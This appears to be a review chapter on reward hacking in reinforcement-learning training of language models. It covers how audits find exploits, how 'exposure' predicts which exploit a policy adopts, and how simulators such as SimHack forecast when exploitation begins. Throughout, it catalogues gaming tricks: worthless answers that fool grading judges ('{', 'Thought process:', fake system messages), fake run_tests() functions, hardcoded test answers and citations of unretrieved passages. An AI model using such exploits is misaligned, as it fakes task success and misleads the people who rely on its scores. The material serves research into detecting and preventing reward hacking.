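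Patches from ordinary agents can also reveal exploitable tasks that an attack missed. In Rajan's audit of DeepSWE, another set of repair tasks, Sonnet 5.5 exploited 9 of 112 tasks. Rajan then examined patches that other models had submitted for the 103 tasks that had not yet been repaired, and found incorrect patches that passed on 8 of those tasks. If the model reviews are right, the attack had missed at least 8 of 17 exploitable tasks.

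On a KernelBench task, Zhong and colleagues saw what happens when an attacker misses exploits. They had Gemini 3 Flash attack the reward function and repair each exploit it found, until three attacks in a row failed. When Gemini could not read the test code, it reached that point in the second round. Claude Opus 4.7 had exploited the original reward function in 61 percent of its attempts, and the same attempts succeeded just as often against the repaired version. When Gemini could read the test code, it kept finding exploits until the eighth round, and none of Opus's attacks succeeded against the resulting reward function.

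## Controlled training experiments: which exploit a policy adopts

The audits of coding environments rarely include training a policy on the audited reward. To find out which exploit a policy adopts, experimenters have to measure the known exploits, write down a prediction, and then train the policy. Lyu and colleagues did this for language models that grade answers to mathematics problems.

### Fourteen patterns, seven judges and one small policy

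The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It was trained on problems with whole-number answers. Another language model, the judge, compared each answer with a reference answer, and its verdict was the only reward. A separate program checked correctness by comparing final answers.

The possible exploits were 14 patterns of worthless answer, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, text formatted to look like a system message, and the claim that a proof exists. Thirteen of the patterns come from *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a study of the robustness of such judges by Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025). Lyu and colleagues measured a judge's false-positive rate for each pattern by submitting an example of it as the answer to 471 problems and counting how often the judge accepted it. The rates varied widely among the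 seven judges. One judge's rate was at most 0.4 percent for every pattern, while another accepted the claim of a proof on 90 percent of the problems.

The starting policy almost never gives such answers, so the experimenters raised its propensity by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of the examples, and these doses were rotated across three versions of the policy so that every pattern received each dose once. The doses didn't depend on what the judges accept, so how common a pattern was did not have to match how often it was accepted. The experimenters then sampled the fine-tuned policy to measure its actual propensity for each pattern.

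### Working out exposure

Exposure is propensity multiplied by the false-positive rate. Each training step used 32 problems with eight answers each, or 256 responses, so exposure times 256 is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training. Lyu and colleagues report exposure as this expected number, and the figures below are in the same unit.

In one run, the starting policy answered "{" 2.46 percent of the time, or about 6.3 responses per step. The judge accepted "{" on 69 percent of problems, so about 4.3 of those would earn a reward. The policy answered "Thought process:" only 0.66 percent of the time, or 1.7 responses per step. The judge accepted 86 percent of these, so about 1.5 would earn a reward. Exposure therefore predicts that the policy will exploit "{" first, although the judge accepts "Thought process:" more often. The table compares this run with one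 that used a different judge.

| Judge | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.3 | step 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.5 | step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | claim of a proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | none |

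The experimenters tested the policy every ten steps and measured the share of answers that were wrong, followed a pattern and fooled the judge. Onset is the first of two consecutive tests in which this share was at least 5 percentage points above its starting value.

### Which pattern came first

The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in 6 of the runs and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs it had neither.

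The 12 runs began from only three fine-tuned policies, so they amount to fewer than 12 independent tests. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained six more starting policies, each with only two patterns in its fine-tuning data. They chose the pairs so that exposure and one of the single factors would give different predictions, as in the table above. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all six runs. Across all nine starting policies, each counted once, exposure was correct for nine, propensity for four and the false-positive rate for two.

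The two-pattern runs used only starting policies for which one pattern clearly had the higher exposure. The experimenters rejected four other starting policies before training because the measured propensities were too close to tell which pattern had the higher exposure. The results therefore don't show how well exposure predicts which pattern a policy adopts when the two exposures are close.

Exposure also helped to predict whether the policy would exploit the judge at all. The lowest exposure of any pattern that the policy exploited in the main runs was 1.92. Of the 21 main runs that combined seeded patterns with hard problems, 13 had a pattern at or above that level. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of those 13 runs and in none of the other eight. The threshold came from the runs with the first four judges. Because a threshold usually fits the results it was chosen from, the nine runs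 with the remaining three judges are a better test, and it was right in eight of them.

The false-positive rate was still useful by itself. In a random pair of one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the runs with the first four judges, the exploited pattern had the higher false-positive rate about 94 percent of the time and the higher exposure about 97 percent of the time. Many judges never accept some patterns, and the false-positive rate is enough to rule those out. Propensity matters more for choosing among the patterns a judge does accept.

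On hard problems, the policy more often exploited the judge that was more accurate on ordinary answers. That judge had extra training to check answers and scored 97.9 percent on ordinary ones, compared with 93.3 percent for the model it came from. The policy exploited it in all three runs and its predecessor in one. It accepted "{" on 63 percent of problems, compared with 13 percent for its predecessor. Huang and colleagues had also found the more accurate judge easier to exploit, using a policy of 7 billion parameters and no seeded patterns.

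### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

The training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it. When a judge accepts a fraction q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets the advantage

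√(7(1 − q)/(8q))

If an exploit is the only accepted answer in a group of eight, q is 1/8 and the advantage is about 2.5. If the judge also accepts six honest answers, q is 7/8 and the advantage falls to about 0.35. The exploit earns the same reward in both groups, but training reinforces it seven times as strongly in the first.

Lyu and colleagues trained on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. The policy exploited the judge on hard problems in 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs and on easy problems in none. The judges accepted the worthless answers 14.7 percent of the time on both sets, but an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. The two sets also drew on different sources of problems, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

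On easy problems, an exploit can have a negative average advantage. The vulnerable judges accepted 61 to 67 percent of all answers to easy problems early in training. A pattern that such a judge accepts on 50 percent of problems does worse than an average answer, so GRPO makes it less common. On hard problems, where these judges accepted about 20 percent of answers, the same pattern does better than average.

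One way to account for this is to subtract the average acceptance rate from the pattern's false-positive rate before multiplying by propensity. In a secondary analysis, the resulting score ranked the exploited pattern above the unexploited one in 99 percent of pairs from the first four judges, compared with 97 percent for exposure.

### Repairing one pattern

A designer who finds an exploit will usually fix it and train again. To simulate this, Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with an added rule that rejected one pattern. Before the repeat runs, they recorded which pattern they expected to appear first. Their predictions were correct in three of the four runs, while predictions based on the false-positive rate were correct in none.

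In two of the runs, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. A designer who ranked the exploits by how often the judge accepts them would have blocked the wrong one first. In the other two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited. The policy switched to a different pattern, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

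The failed prediction fits the group-advantage explanation. Based on exposure, the policy was expected to adopt the fake system message, which the judge accepted 30 percent of the time. But the judge accepted 26 percent of all the policy's answers, so the message did little better than an average answer and did not spread. The policy instead exploited a pattern that ranked third by exposure.

### Later takeovers

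A policy may later replace the first exploit it adopts with another. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the policy adopted the other pattern 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first, and that pattern had replaced the first by the end of training. The later pattern's initial exposure was only 0.9 to 1.5, below the level that seemed necessary for a first exploit.

The run with "{" and "Thought process:" shows how this happens. The judge accepted about 22 percent of the starting policy's answers, but its false-positive rate was 69 percent for "{" and 86 percent for "Thought process:". Both patterns therefore did better than average, and "{" spread faster because it was more common. Once "{" filled most of a group, the average acceptance rate approached 69 percent, so "{" answers no longer did much better than average. "Thought process:" still did, and it reached onset ten steps after "{".

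In all six of the study's runs with a later exploit, the judge accepted the later pattern more readily than the first. For a later exploit to take hold, the policy must also keep producing that pattern. In one two-pattern run, the policy had stopped producing the more readily accepted pattern and kept using the first exploit. The false-positive rate therefore matters more in a long training run than the count of first exploits suggests.

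### The behaviour that comes with an exploit

Exposure counts rewards but doesn't measure what else the policy learns while collecting them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted faults in a program that checks decimal sums. One faulty version accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and another any answer containing "python". They did not adjust the policy's propensity to produce either word.

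With the "Certainly" exploit, the policy began its answers with that word and mostly still calculated correctly. With the "python" exploit, it wrote Python-like code and then made up the output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports a final accuracy of 64.3 percent for "Certainly" and 0.6 percent for "python", compared with 85.6 percent for training with an accurate checker.

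Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many short phrases. Two measurements accounted for most of the outcomes: how often the phrase appeared at the start of training, and whether answers containing it were more or less accurate than average. Common phrases that went with wrong answers made accuracy collapse, while rare ones died out. Rare phrases that went with correct answers could still spread, because training rewarded those answers anyway. Judging such a phrase only by its initial frequency would underestimate how far it could spread.

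They also tested a checker that accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one. When they halved that range so that it lay entirely above or below the correct answer, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers, but the trained policy was less accurate, probably because the remaining errors all pushed it in the same direction. A partial repair can therefore make training worse even if it lowers the false-positive rate.

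### What a search of the reward leaves out

Falsification that searches only the inputs of a reward function, as Ray's fuzzing does, measures something like the false-positive rate. The search doesn't use the policy, so it gives the designer only half of the information needed to estimate exposure.

Showing that a pattern is unlikely to be the first exploit can take little effort. If a pattern is absent from all 4,000 samples that Lyu and colleagues took from a starting policy on one set of problems, its exposure is at most 0.19 with 95 percent confidence. That is about a tenth of the lowest exposure at which a first exploit appeared, so for this policy and length of training, it is good evidence that the pattern won't be first.

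When a search returns an exact string, the designer can also calculate the probability that the starting policy writes it, without sampling. When Lyu and colleagues checked their method by replacing the measured propensity with this probability, the predictions were just as good. Predictions from the average log probability per token were barely better than chance, because the average favours short, repetitive strings. But the fine-tuning had taught the policy these exact strings. An exploit that arises naturally can have many wordings, so the probability of a single wording would understate the exploit's propensity.

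A designer could therefore search the reward for counterexamples, estimate how often the starting policy produces each one, and repair the most frequent first. The takeovers are a reason to then repair readily accepted exploits that are less common but still appear in samples. The ranking matters less if the designer can repair everything the search finds.

### Natural propensities and unknown patterns

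The main weakness of the experiment is that the propensities were artificial. In the 12 main runs with exploitation, the patterns had replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. In the two-pattern runs, the share was 3 to 3.8 percent, which is closer to ordinary contamination. Before any seeding, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses matched a pattern. Even if a judge accepted all of them, the exposure would be below 0.03, about one-seventieth of the lowest exposure of any first exploit. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation in the three comparison runs without seeded patterns, as exposure predicts.

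Other policies do find exploits without seeding. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 5 of 10 training runs against a judge collapsed, mostly because the policy began to submit empty answers. In another, 94 percent of the policy's outputs became "Thought process:". These cases confirm that natural propensities can be high enough for this, but they don't show that exposure would have identified the exploit in advance.

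The experiment also covers only one small policy, trained for 300 steps, and 14 patterns that researchers already knew. A larger policy may find an exploit that isn't on any list, and researchers can't use exposure to rank an exploit that nobody has found. The experimenters did not test whether a search would have discovered the 14 patterns.

### One exploit for all problems, or a different one for each

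The 14 patterns are reusable, since "{" can fool a judge on any problem, but a wrong program that passes one coding exercise's weak tests is usually useless for the next. In Zhang's experiment with short Python exercises, the original tests accepted about 15 percent of the starting model's programs that the extra tests rejected, according to Gupta and Joshi. These apparent false positives were common from the start, but their share did not grow over 800 training steps.

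Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, offer a possible explanation using a model small enough that they could calculate the probability of every answer. The model has about 100,000 parameters and learned 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem, their reward accepted the correct product and one wrong answer. They kept the false-positive rate fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

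At the start, about 13 percent of the rewarded answers were wrong. When each problem accepted a different wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5 percent. When all 64 problems accepted the same one, the share ended at 16 percent on average, though it varied greatly between runs. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so reinforcing a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on the others. Training on problems that reject that answer then makes it less likely again. When each problem had its own copy of the model, sharing the wrong answer no longer made a difference.

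Li and colleagues also compared two repairs that removed equally many accepted wrong answers, so an audit that only counted errors would have rated them as equal. Removing the shared wrong answer led to 98.7 percent accuracy after training, compared with 90.9 percent for removing the scattered ones. At three times the learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points.

The model is tiny, and whether training increased or reduced exploitation depended on the learning rate. Li and colleagues present the link to Zhang's result as a hypothesis, but the link suggests that a designer should calculate exposure for a behaviour that works across many tasks, such as editing the test file, instead of adding up unrelated mistakes.

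### HERALD: editing the logged runs of a search agent

HERALD, the audit by Liu and colleagues, covers a reward function for agents that search a document collection, answer a question and cite the passages they used. The function awards points for a correct, well-supported answer and deducts points for searches, invalid actions, length and several kinds of suspicious behaviour. An agent can game it by citing a real passage it never retrieved.

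Liu and colleagues looked for exploits by editing logged runs. Each edit changed one feature but not the question or the answer. An attack succeeded if the edited run received at least as much reward as the original. Neither deleting all the searches nor citing a nonexistent passage succeeded on any of the 593 questions.

Replacing a citation with a real but unretrieved passage succeeded in 4.30 percent of cases when a simple word-matching rule chose the passage, and in 6.66 percent when the attacker could try up to eight passages and keep the one with the highest reward. The second figure is a worst case, because calculating the reward requires the reference answers, which an agent doesn't have.

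The reward already penalized unretrieved citations, but only by about 0.08 points. When Liu and colleagues increased this penalty by 1.2 points, no attack succeeded, which by the zero-event bound means a success rate of at most 0.50 percent. They also tried every combination of this increase with stronger penalties for missing searches and nonexistent citations. Every combination that included the increased penalty for unretrieved citations stopped the attack, and no other combination did. The increase of 1.2 points exceeded the largest gain from any attack under the original reward, which was 0.81 points. Half that increase left 3.2 percent of attacks successful.

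### How an added penalty can cancel a repair

A larger bundle of penalties did worse than the single repair, with a worst-case success rate of 3.37 percent. One of the extra penalties deducted 0.8 points if an agent cited a passage that the dataset doesn't list as supporting the answer. An attack could remove this penalty by replacing the citation that caused it.

In one logged run, replacing the citation changed the reward as follows:

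| Reward function | Calculation | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| original | | +0.81375 |
| stronger penalty for unretrieved citations | 0.81375 − 1.2 | −0.38625 |
| larger bundle | −0.38625 + 0.8 | +0.41375 |

The single repair made the attack unprofitable. The larger bundle made it profitable again because the honest run received the extra penalty of 0.8 and the edited run did not. Among runs already receiving this penalty, 13.92 percent of attacks succeeded in the worst case, compared with 0.22 percent among the others.

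Attacks lost an average of 2.13 points under the bundle and 1.69 under the single repair, so the bundle looks stricter, but the average doesn't reveal the problem. The bundle also penalized about a quarter of the runs that followed the rules for searching and citing. A designer who adds a penalty should therefore retest the whole reward function, including on runs that already have another fault.

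Liu and colleagues repeated the audit on logged runs from four language models. Under the original reward, 11 to 20 percent of attacks succeeded in the worst case, depending on the model, and none did after the single repair. The exploit is therefore real and not specific to one model's runs.

### Training with and without the repair

Liu and colleagues then trained one policy on the original reward and one on the repaired reward. Both runs used the same starting policy, random seed, question order and token budget. With only one run for each reward, the comparison can't separate the effect of the repair from ordinary variation between runs.

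In the run with the repaired reward, unretrieved citations appeared in only 18 of 58,368 trajectories, or 0.03 percent. The 18 came from seven GRPO groups, and in two of them the penalty had no effect on the advantages. Liu and colleagues explain that if every trajectory in a group receives the same penalty, subtracting the group's average removes it. That can't account for both groups, because each group had eight trajectories, and two fully penalized groups would have contained 16 of the 18, leaving only two for the other five. The penalty can also have no effect if a single penalized trajectory already had the lowest reward and the other seven were tied. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the same advantages however far behind that trajectory falls.

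The repair did not reduce unretrieved citations. In tests after training, the policy trained on the original reward produced none in 3,840 trajectories, and the policy trained on the repaired reward produced seven. Seven is too few to conclude that the repair made them more common.

The policy trained on the repaired reward had citation precision 2.0 percentage points higher and cited 1.5 percentage points more of the supporting passages. These gains may well be chance differences between two runs, because the penalty had changed the advantages in only five of about 7,300 groups.

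Low exposure helps to explain why the policy trained on the original reward did not adopt the exploit. Unretrieved citations appeared 18 times in 912 training updates, or about 0.02 times per update. Even if all of them had earned reward, this would be about a hundredth of the lowest exposure at which Lyu and colleagues saw a first exploit, though their threshold may not apply to a search agent. Both studies found exploits that earn reward, but Lyu and colleagues had taught their policy to produce them, while the search agent almost never did.

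## Controlled training experiments: when exploitation begins

Exposure predicts which exploit a policy adopts first, but a designer may also need to know when the policy will adopt it. An exploit that a policy adopts at step 400 does no harm in a run that ends at step 300. An early approach replaces training with an optimizer that needs less compute and measures how the true score changes as the optimization gets stronger.

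### Choosing the best of n answers

Best-of-n selection optimizes a language model's answers without training the model. The designer samples n answers to a prompt from the starting policy, scores them with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. Raising n makes the optimization stronger.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning. As in the later Adv-RM experiments, they replaced human judgement with a large reward model and optimized answers against smaller models trained on its preferences. The large model's score, which they treated as the true score, first rose and then fell as optimization continued.

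They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score R followed these curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

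α describes how quickly the true score improves at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. The two optimizers have different values of α and β. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the scores up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

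Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same change in true score. Its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while that of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. The same KL divergence therefore reflects different amounts of exploitation under the two methods. The methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal reward-model scores, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher true score.

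Best-of-n can thus give an early sign that a reward model and an independent check disagree about the best answers. But it can't search far from the starting policy, since reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion samples per prompt. The curves also show average scores, so they don't identify the exploit or the training step at which it begins.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the reinforcement learning curve in methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the true score, the curve had half the error of a quadratic fit. The curve's shape may therefore be fairly general, but a designer still needs data from the new setting to estimate α and β.

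### Sudden shifts as agents grow more capable

Smooth curves are less useful if behaviour changes abruptly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies of different sizes on their nine faulty rewards. In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, it dropped sharply once the policy passed a certain size.

One of these cases involved cars joining a highway from a ramp. The designer wanted short journeys, but the reward measured the cars' average speed. Small policies let their car merge, which slightly slowed the others. Larger policies stopped it on the ramp, so the many cars on the highway kept their speed. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car's delay also raised the average journey time. A trial training run with a small policy would not have revealed the exploit.

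Other kinds of capability had similar effects. When Pan and colleagues gave the traffic policy finer control of its acceleration, the reward it was trained on stayed about the same, but the true reward fell. In a river-flying game, one reward that isn't among the five cases gave too little weight to smooth movement. With longer training on it, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that policy size had little effect. The true scores of their policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Size may matter most when an exploit needs a strategy that small policies don't learn. When any policy can carry out the exploit, a small model may be an adequate stand-in for a large one. The later experiments mostly concern exploits of this second kind.

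### Starting rate and time to takeover

In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect, a company that provides tools for training models, describes training runs that cost less than a dollar each. A language model with 1 billion parameters wrote stories about an ancient forest, and a hidden part of the reward gave a higher score for using a particular word. The company recorded how often the model used each rewarded word before training and how many training steps passed before half of the stories contained it.

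| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

Exploitation took longer with rarer words. "Tuesday" had reached 47.7 percent at step 100 and was still rising. Prime Intellect concludes that rare exploits take longer to develop but are never safe.

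The evidence for the rarest words is limited, however. All the starting percentages are multiples of 1/640, so they probably come from 640 stories, in which "Tuesday" appeared once and "copper" twice. One appearance in 640 is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.9 percent. The experiment also provides little evidence about much rarer behaviour. A run of 100 steps produced 12,800 stories, so an exploit with a starting rate of one in a million would probably never have appeared for training to reinforce.

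The results also suggest that an exposure threshold from one experiment doesn't apply in another. "Copper" started at about 0.4 rewarded uses per step, a fifth of the lowest exposure at which Lyu and colleagues saw a first exploit, but it took over within 45 steps. Prime Intellect's learning rate was 100 times higher, which may explain much of the difference.

In another set of runs, the hidden word was always "silver" and the model had to follow rules such as avoiding commas. Prime Intellect varied how the reward scored these rules. When a response had to satisfy all of them to earn any task reward, "silver" appeared in half of the responses after 38 steps. When the reward averaged the scores for each rule, this took 58 steps. With only the easiest rule, it took 47 steps.

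Prime Intellect explains this as competition between the task and the exploit. If every response in a group fails the task, or every response succeeds, their scores differ only because of the hidden word. If the model can steadily improve at the task, training can also reinforce better task performance. Prime Intellect also tried banning the letter "v", which should have discouraged "silver", but exploitation increased, apparently because the ban made the rest of the task harder.

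In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, easy problems led to no exploitation. An exploit replaced a correct answer, so it earned nothing extra on a problem the policy could already solve. "Silver", by contrast, earns a bonus on top of the task reward. Easy tasks therefore protect against exploits that replace the honest solution, but not against those that can accompany it.

### Estimating rates too small to sample

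If training can make a rare exploit common, a designer would like to measure the exploit's rate even when ordinary sampling finds nothing. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes an attempt to do this with importance sampling. The non-profit research group fine-tuned a copy of the policy on exploits, then had the original policy continue from the opening words of the copy's reasoning. This made exploits more frequent, so the group had to give each one less weight. If the original policy is a ten-thousandth as likely as the copy to write a given opening, an exploit that follows it counts as one ten-thousandth of an exploit.

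At the first checkpoint, this method estimated the exploit rate at 3 in a billion, while ordinary sampling put it at about 3 in 10,000. The method searched for exploits that follow reasoning about cheating, but most early exploits arose without such reasoning. Of 56 exploits that EleutherAI examined from another early checkpoint, 62.5 percent had no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning. The policy seems to have found these by accident while trying to solve the problem. Auditing a model by asking it to cheat may miss such exploits.

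The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. Over the first three checkpoints, the trend perfectly separated six cases in which the exploit rate later passed 10 percent from ten in which it did not. With only two checkpoints, the separation was good but not perfect. Eight of the ten cases, however, came from a control model that EleutherAI had never trained on exploits, which made the task much easier. The experiment also used fine-tuning on examples instead of reinforcement learning. Because the method needed checkpoints from the run itself, the result is evidence for an early warning during training, not for a forecast made beforehand.

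The choice of model also matters. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models trained by reinforcement learning were very slow to exploit coding tasks unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In fine-tuning experiments, GPT-OSS models generalized exploits from one coding problem to another much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. The dataset had 26 kinds of exploit spread over about 750 problems, which may have slowed learning for the same reason that scattered errors faded in the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues.

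### Exploits that accompany good answers

Two exploits that are equally frequent at the start of training can still become common at different times if one tends to appear in good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a language-model judge that scored answers against written criteria. They added 0.5 to the score whenever a second judge detected a planted feature, such as self-praise or particular words. They kept the original score as a measure of quality.

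They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in eight settings and saw exploitation in six, beginning between steps 68 and 478. For each run, they used the first 60 steps to calculate an odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful answer contained the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. For example, if 20 percent of successful answers and 10 percent of unsuccessful ones contain it, the ratio is 0.25/0.11, or about 2.25.

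Features with lower ratios generally took longer to spread. On instruction-following tasks, the rewarded words had a ratio of 1.09 and began to spread at step 116. A required format had a ratio of 0.86 and began at step 301, and self-praise had a ratio of 0.53 and began at step 478. The runs on medical questions mostly followed the same pattern. If a feature tends to appear in good answers, training on the task itself would make it more common, which would help the exploit begin sooner.

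The evidence comes from only six runs, and Wang and colleagues took their measurements after training had begun. A designer could calculate the same ratio from samples of the starting policy, but measuring a very rare feature would take many samples.

The point at which exploitation begins also doesn't determine how fast it grows afterwards. In five of the six runs, exploitation rose by at least 40 percent in the 100 steps after it began, but the required format spread more slowly. When Wang and colleagues asked the starting model to produce each feature, it succeeded only 66 percent of the time for the format, compared with at least 95 percent for the others.

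### SimHack and the training recipe

All these measurements describe the policy, the task or the exploit. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) also varied the training recipe, which includes the order of the problems, the number of answers per problem and the learning rate. They recorded 325 training runs under 33 recipes, using models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode programming problems.

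Two training environments each had a planted loophole. In the first, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution but didn't show the function. The model could write its own version, and any solution that passed that version earned the reward. In the second, code earned the reward if it passed the examples in the prompt, so the model could hardcode their answers.

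Onset was the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers used the exploit. The starting rate did not determine it, since one policy with a higher rate took substantially longer to reach onset than another with a lower rate. Even with the same starting policy, changes to the recipe moved the onset:

- **Problem order:** starting with easy problems led to an earlier onset than many other orders, perhaps because the hard problems at the end gave correct solutions little chance to compete with the exploit.
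- **Answers per problem:** more answers led to an earlier onset. They give the model more chances to find the exploit, although each step then also uses more data.
- **Learning rate:** changing it shifted the onset too.

Exploitation also began at different steps in repeated runs of the same recipe, so Deng and colleagues tried to predict a range of likely onsets for each recipe instead of a single step.

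### How the simulator works

SimHack doesn't simulate the neural network. For each problem, it stores the shares of answers that are correct, exploit the reward or do neither. It estimates the starting shares by sampling the policy before training, then repeats these steps:

1. It selects the next problems in the order that the recipe specifies.
2. It draws a random set of outcomes for each problem according to the current shares. With 16 answers, it might draw two correct ones, one exploit and 13 others.
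3. It compares each answer's reward with the average for that problem, as GRPO does.
4. It updates the shares for every problem, including those it didn't select.

The update changes log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of each share to the share of "other" answers. Suppose a problem starts with 10 percent correct answers, 2 percent exploits and 88 percent others. If training adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a correct answer and 2 to those of an exploit, the shares become about 14, 12 and 74 percent. Exploits are then about six times as common as before, while correct answers are only about 1.4 times as common.

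Deng and colleagues set the size of each update by using real training runs to fit numbers for how strongly an outcome on one problem affects behaviour on others. For example, if the model learns to write a fake run_tests() on one problem, it will probably do so more often on others. Repeated runs of the simulation give a range of onsets because their random draws differ.

The fitted numbers can also indicate which individual problems help an exploit spread. One of the highest-ranked problems is to count the ways to colour a grid. A typical exploit returned 580986 for a 5×5 grid, the answer to one of the examples, and zero for most other sizes. Such blatant hardcoding was at first much rarer than ordinary wrong code that happened to pass the examples, but it eventually dominated.

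### Forecasts compared with real runs

In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model under one recipe, then used it to predict when exploitation would begin in the 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes. They had trained the larger model ten times with each recipe. For comparison, they used five of each recipe's ten runs to predict the other five, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

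| Forecast | Median error in onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

SimHack had the smaller error on six recipes, tied on one and did slightly worse on one. The tie was at the lower learning rate, where both forecasts had zero error. Most of those runs probably never reached onset, and for such runs Deng and colleagues recorded the final step. Without that recipe, the average error is about 13 percent for SimHack and 27 percent for the other forecast, so the comparison hardly changes.

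A simulator can predict onset better than real runs because onsets vary so much that five runs give an unreliable estimate of a recipe's median. The random splits also increase the real runs' error, because if one half of the ten runs happens to have late onsets, the other half must have early ones. The halves therefore differ from each other about twice as much as either differs from the average of all ten. A forecast equal to that average would have had an error of roughly 12 percent, about the same as SimHack's, so SimHack did about as well as this test allows.

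SimHack was only slightly better at predicting the early onsets, which matter most to a cautious designer. Its loss for the 20th percentile, the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset, was 7.9 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for the five real runs.

Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose among problem orders they had designed by hand to delay exploitation. They trained the larger model with the four most promising orders and with four simpler ones for comparison: random, easiest first, most exploit-prone first, and most exploit-prone last. With the chosen orders, exploitation began 96.6 percent later on average. Until then, the model also produced correct code more often, a relative increase of 4.7 percent. The chosen orders delayed exploitation but did not remove the loophole.

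### What a forecast requires

SimHack needs training runs in the same environment and on the same pool of problems. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model, so they save compute only if a designer wants to compare at least three recipes.

That figure leaves out the sampling of the starting policy. Deng and colleagues took 1,024 samples for each of 992 problems, or about a million answers. An average training run of the larger model at the default settings produced about 49,000 answers, so the sampling required about as many answers as 20 training runs, but no training updates. Fewer samples might be enough, and the same samples can be used for every recipe with the same starting policy.

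The method also needs a detector for the exploit. A designer with a detector could instead penalize the exploit during training, but Deng and colleagues warn that this can teach a model to hide what it is doing. SimHack can use the detector without making it part of the reward. However, it can't discover exploits, and would count an unknown one as correct or as "other".

The numerical results cover only the run_tests() loophole. For the hardcoding loophole, Deng and colleagues compared simulated and real runs under only one recipe. Both models belong to the Qwen3 family, so the transfer from the small model to the large one may not extend to other families. It also may not extend to the kind of exploit that Pan and colleagues found only in larger policies.

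### Ranking exploits and ranking recipes

Lyu and colleagues found that a measurement of the starting policy could forecast when exploitation would begin. In their main runs, the onset of the first exploit was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure, so an exploit with twice the exposure began in about half the time. Before ten further runs, they used this relationship to set a 90 percent window for the onset. The predicted exploit came first in nine of those runs, and each time it began within the window.

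This is compatible with Deng and colleagues' finding that the starting rate doesn't determine the onset. Lyu and colleagues kept the learning rate, the number of answers and the length of training fixed. Exploits within one run also share the same order of problems, so the one that earns more rewards at the start has an advantage. In SimHack's main test, all eight recipes began with the same policy, problems and loophole, so their starting rates were identical and couldn't be used to rank them.

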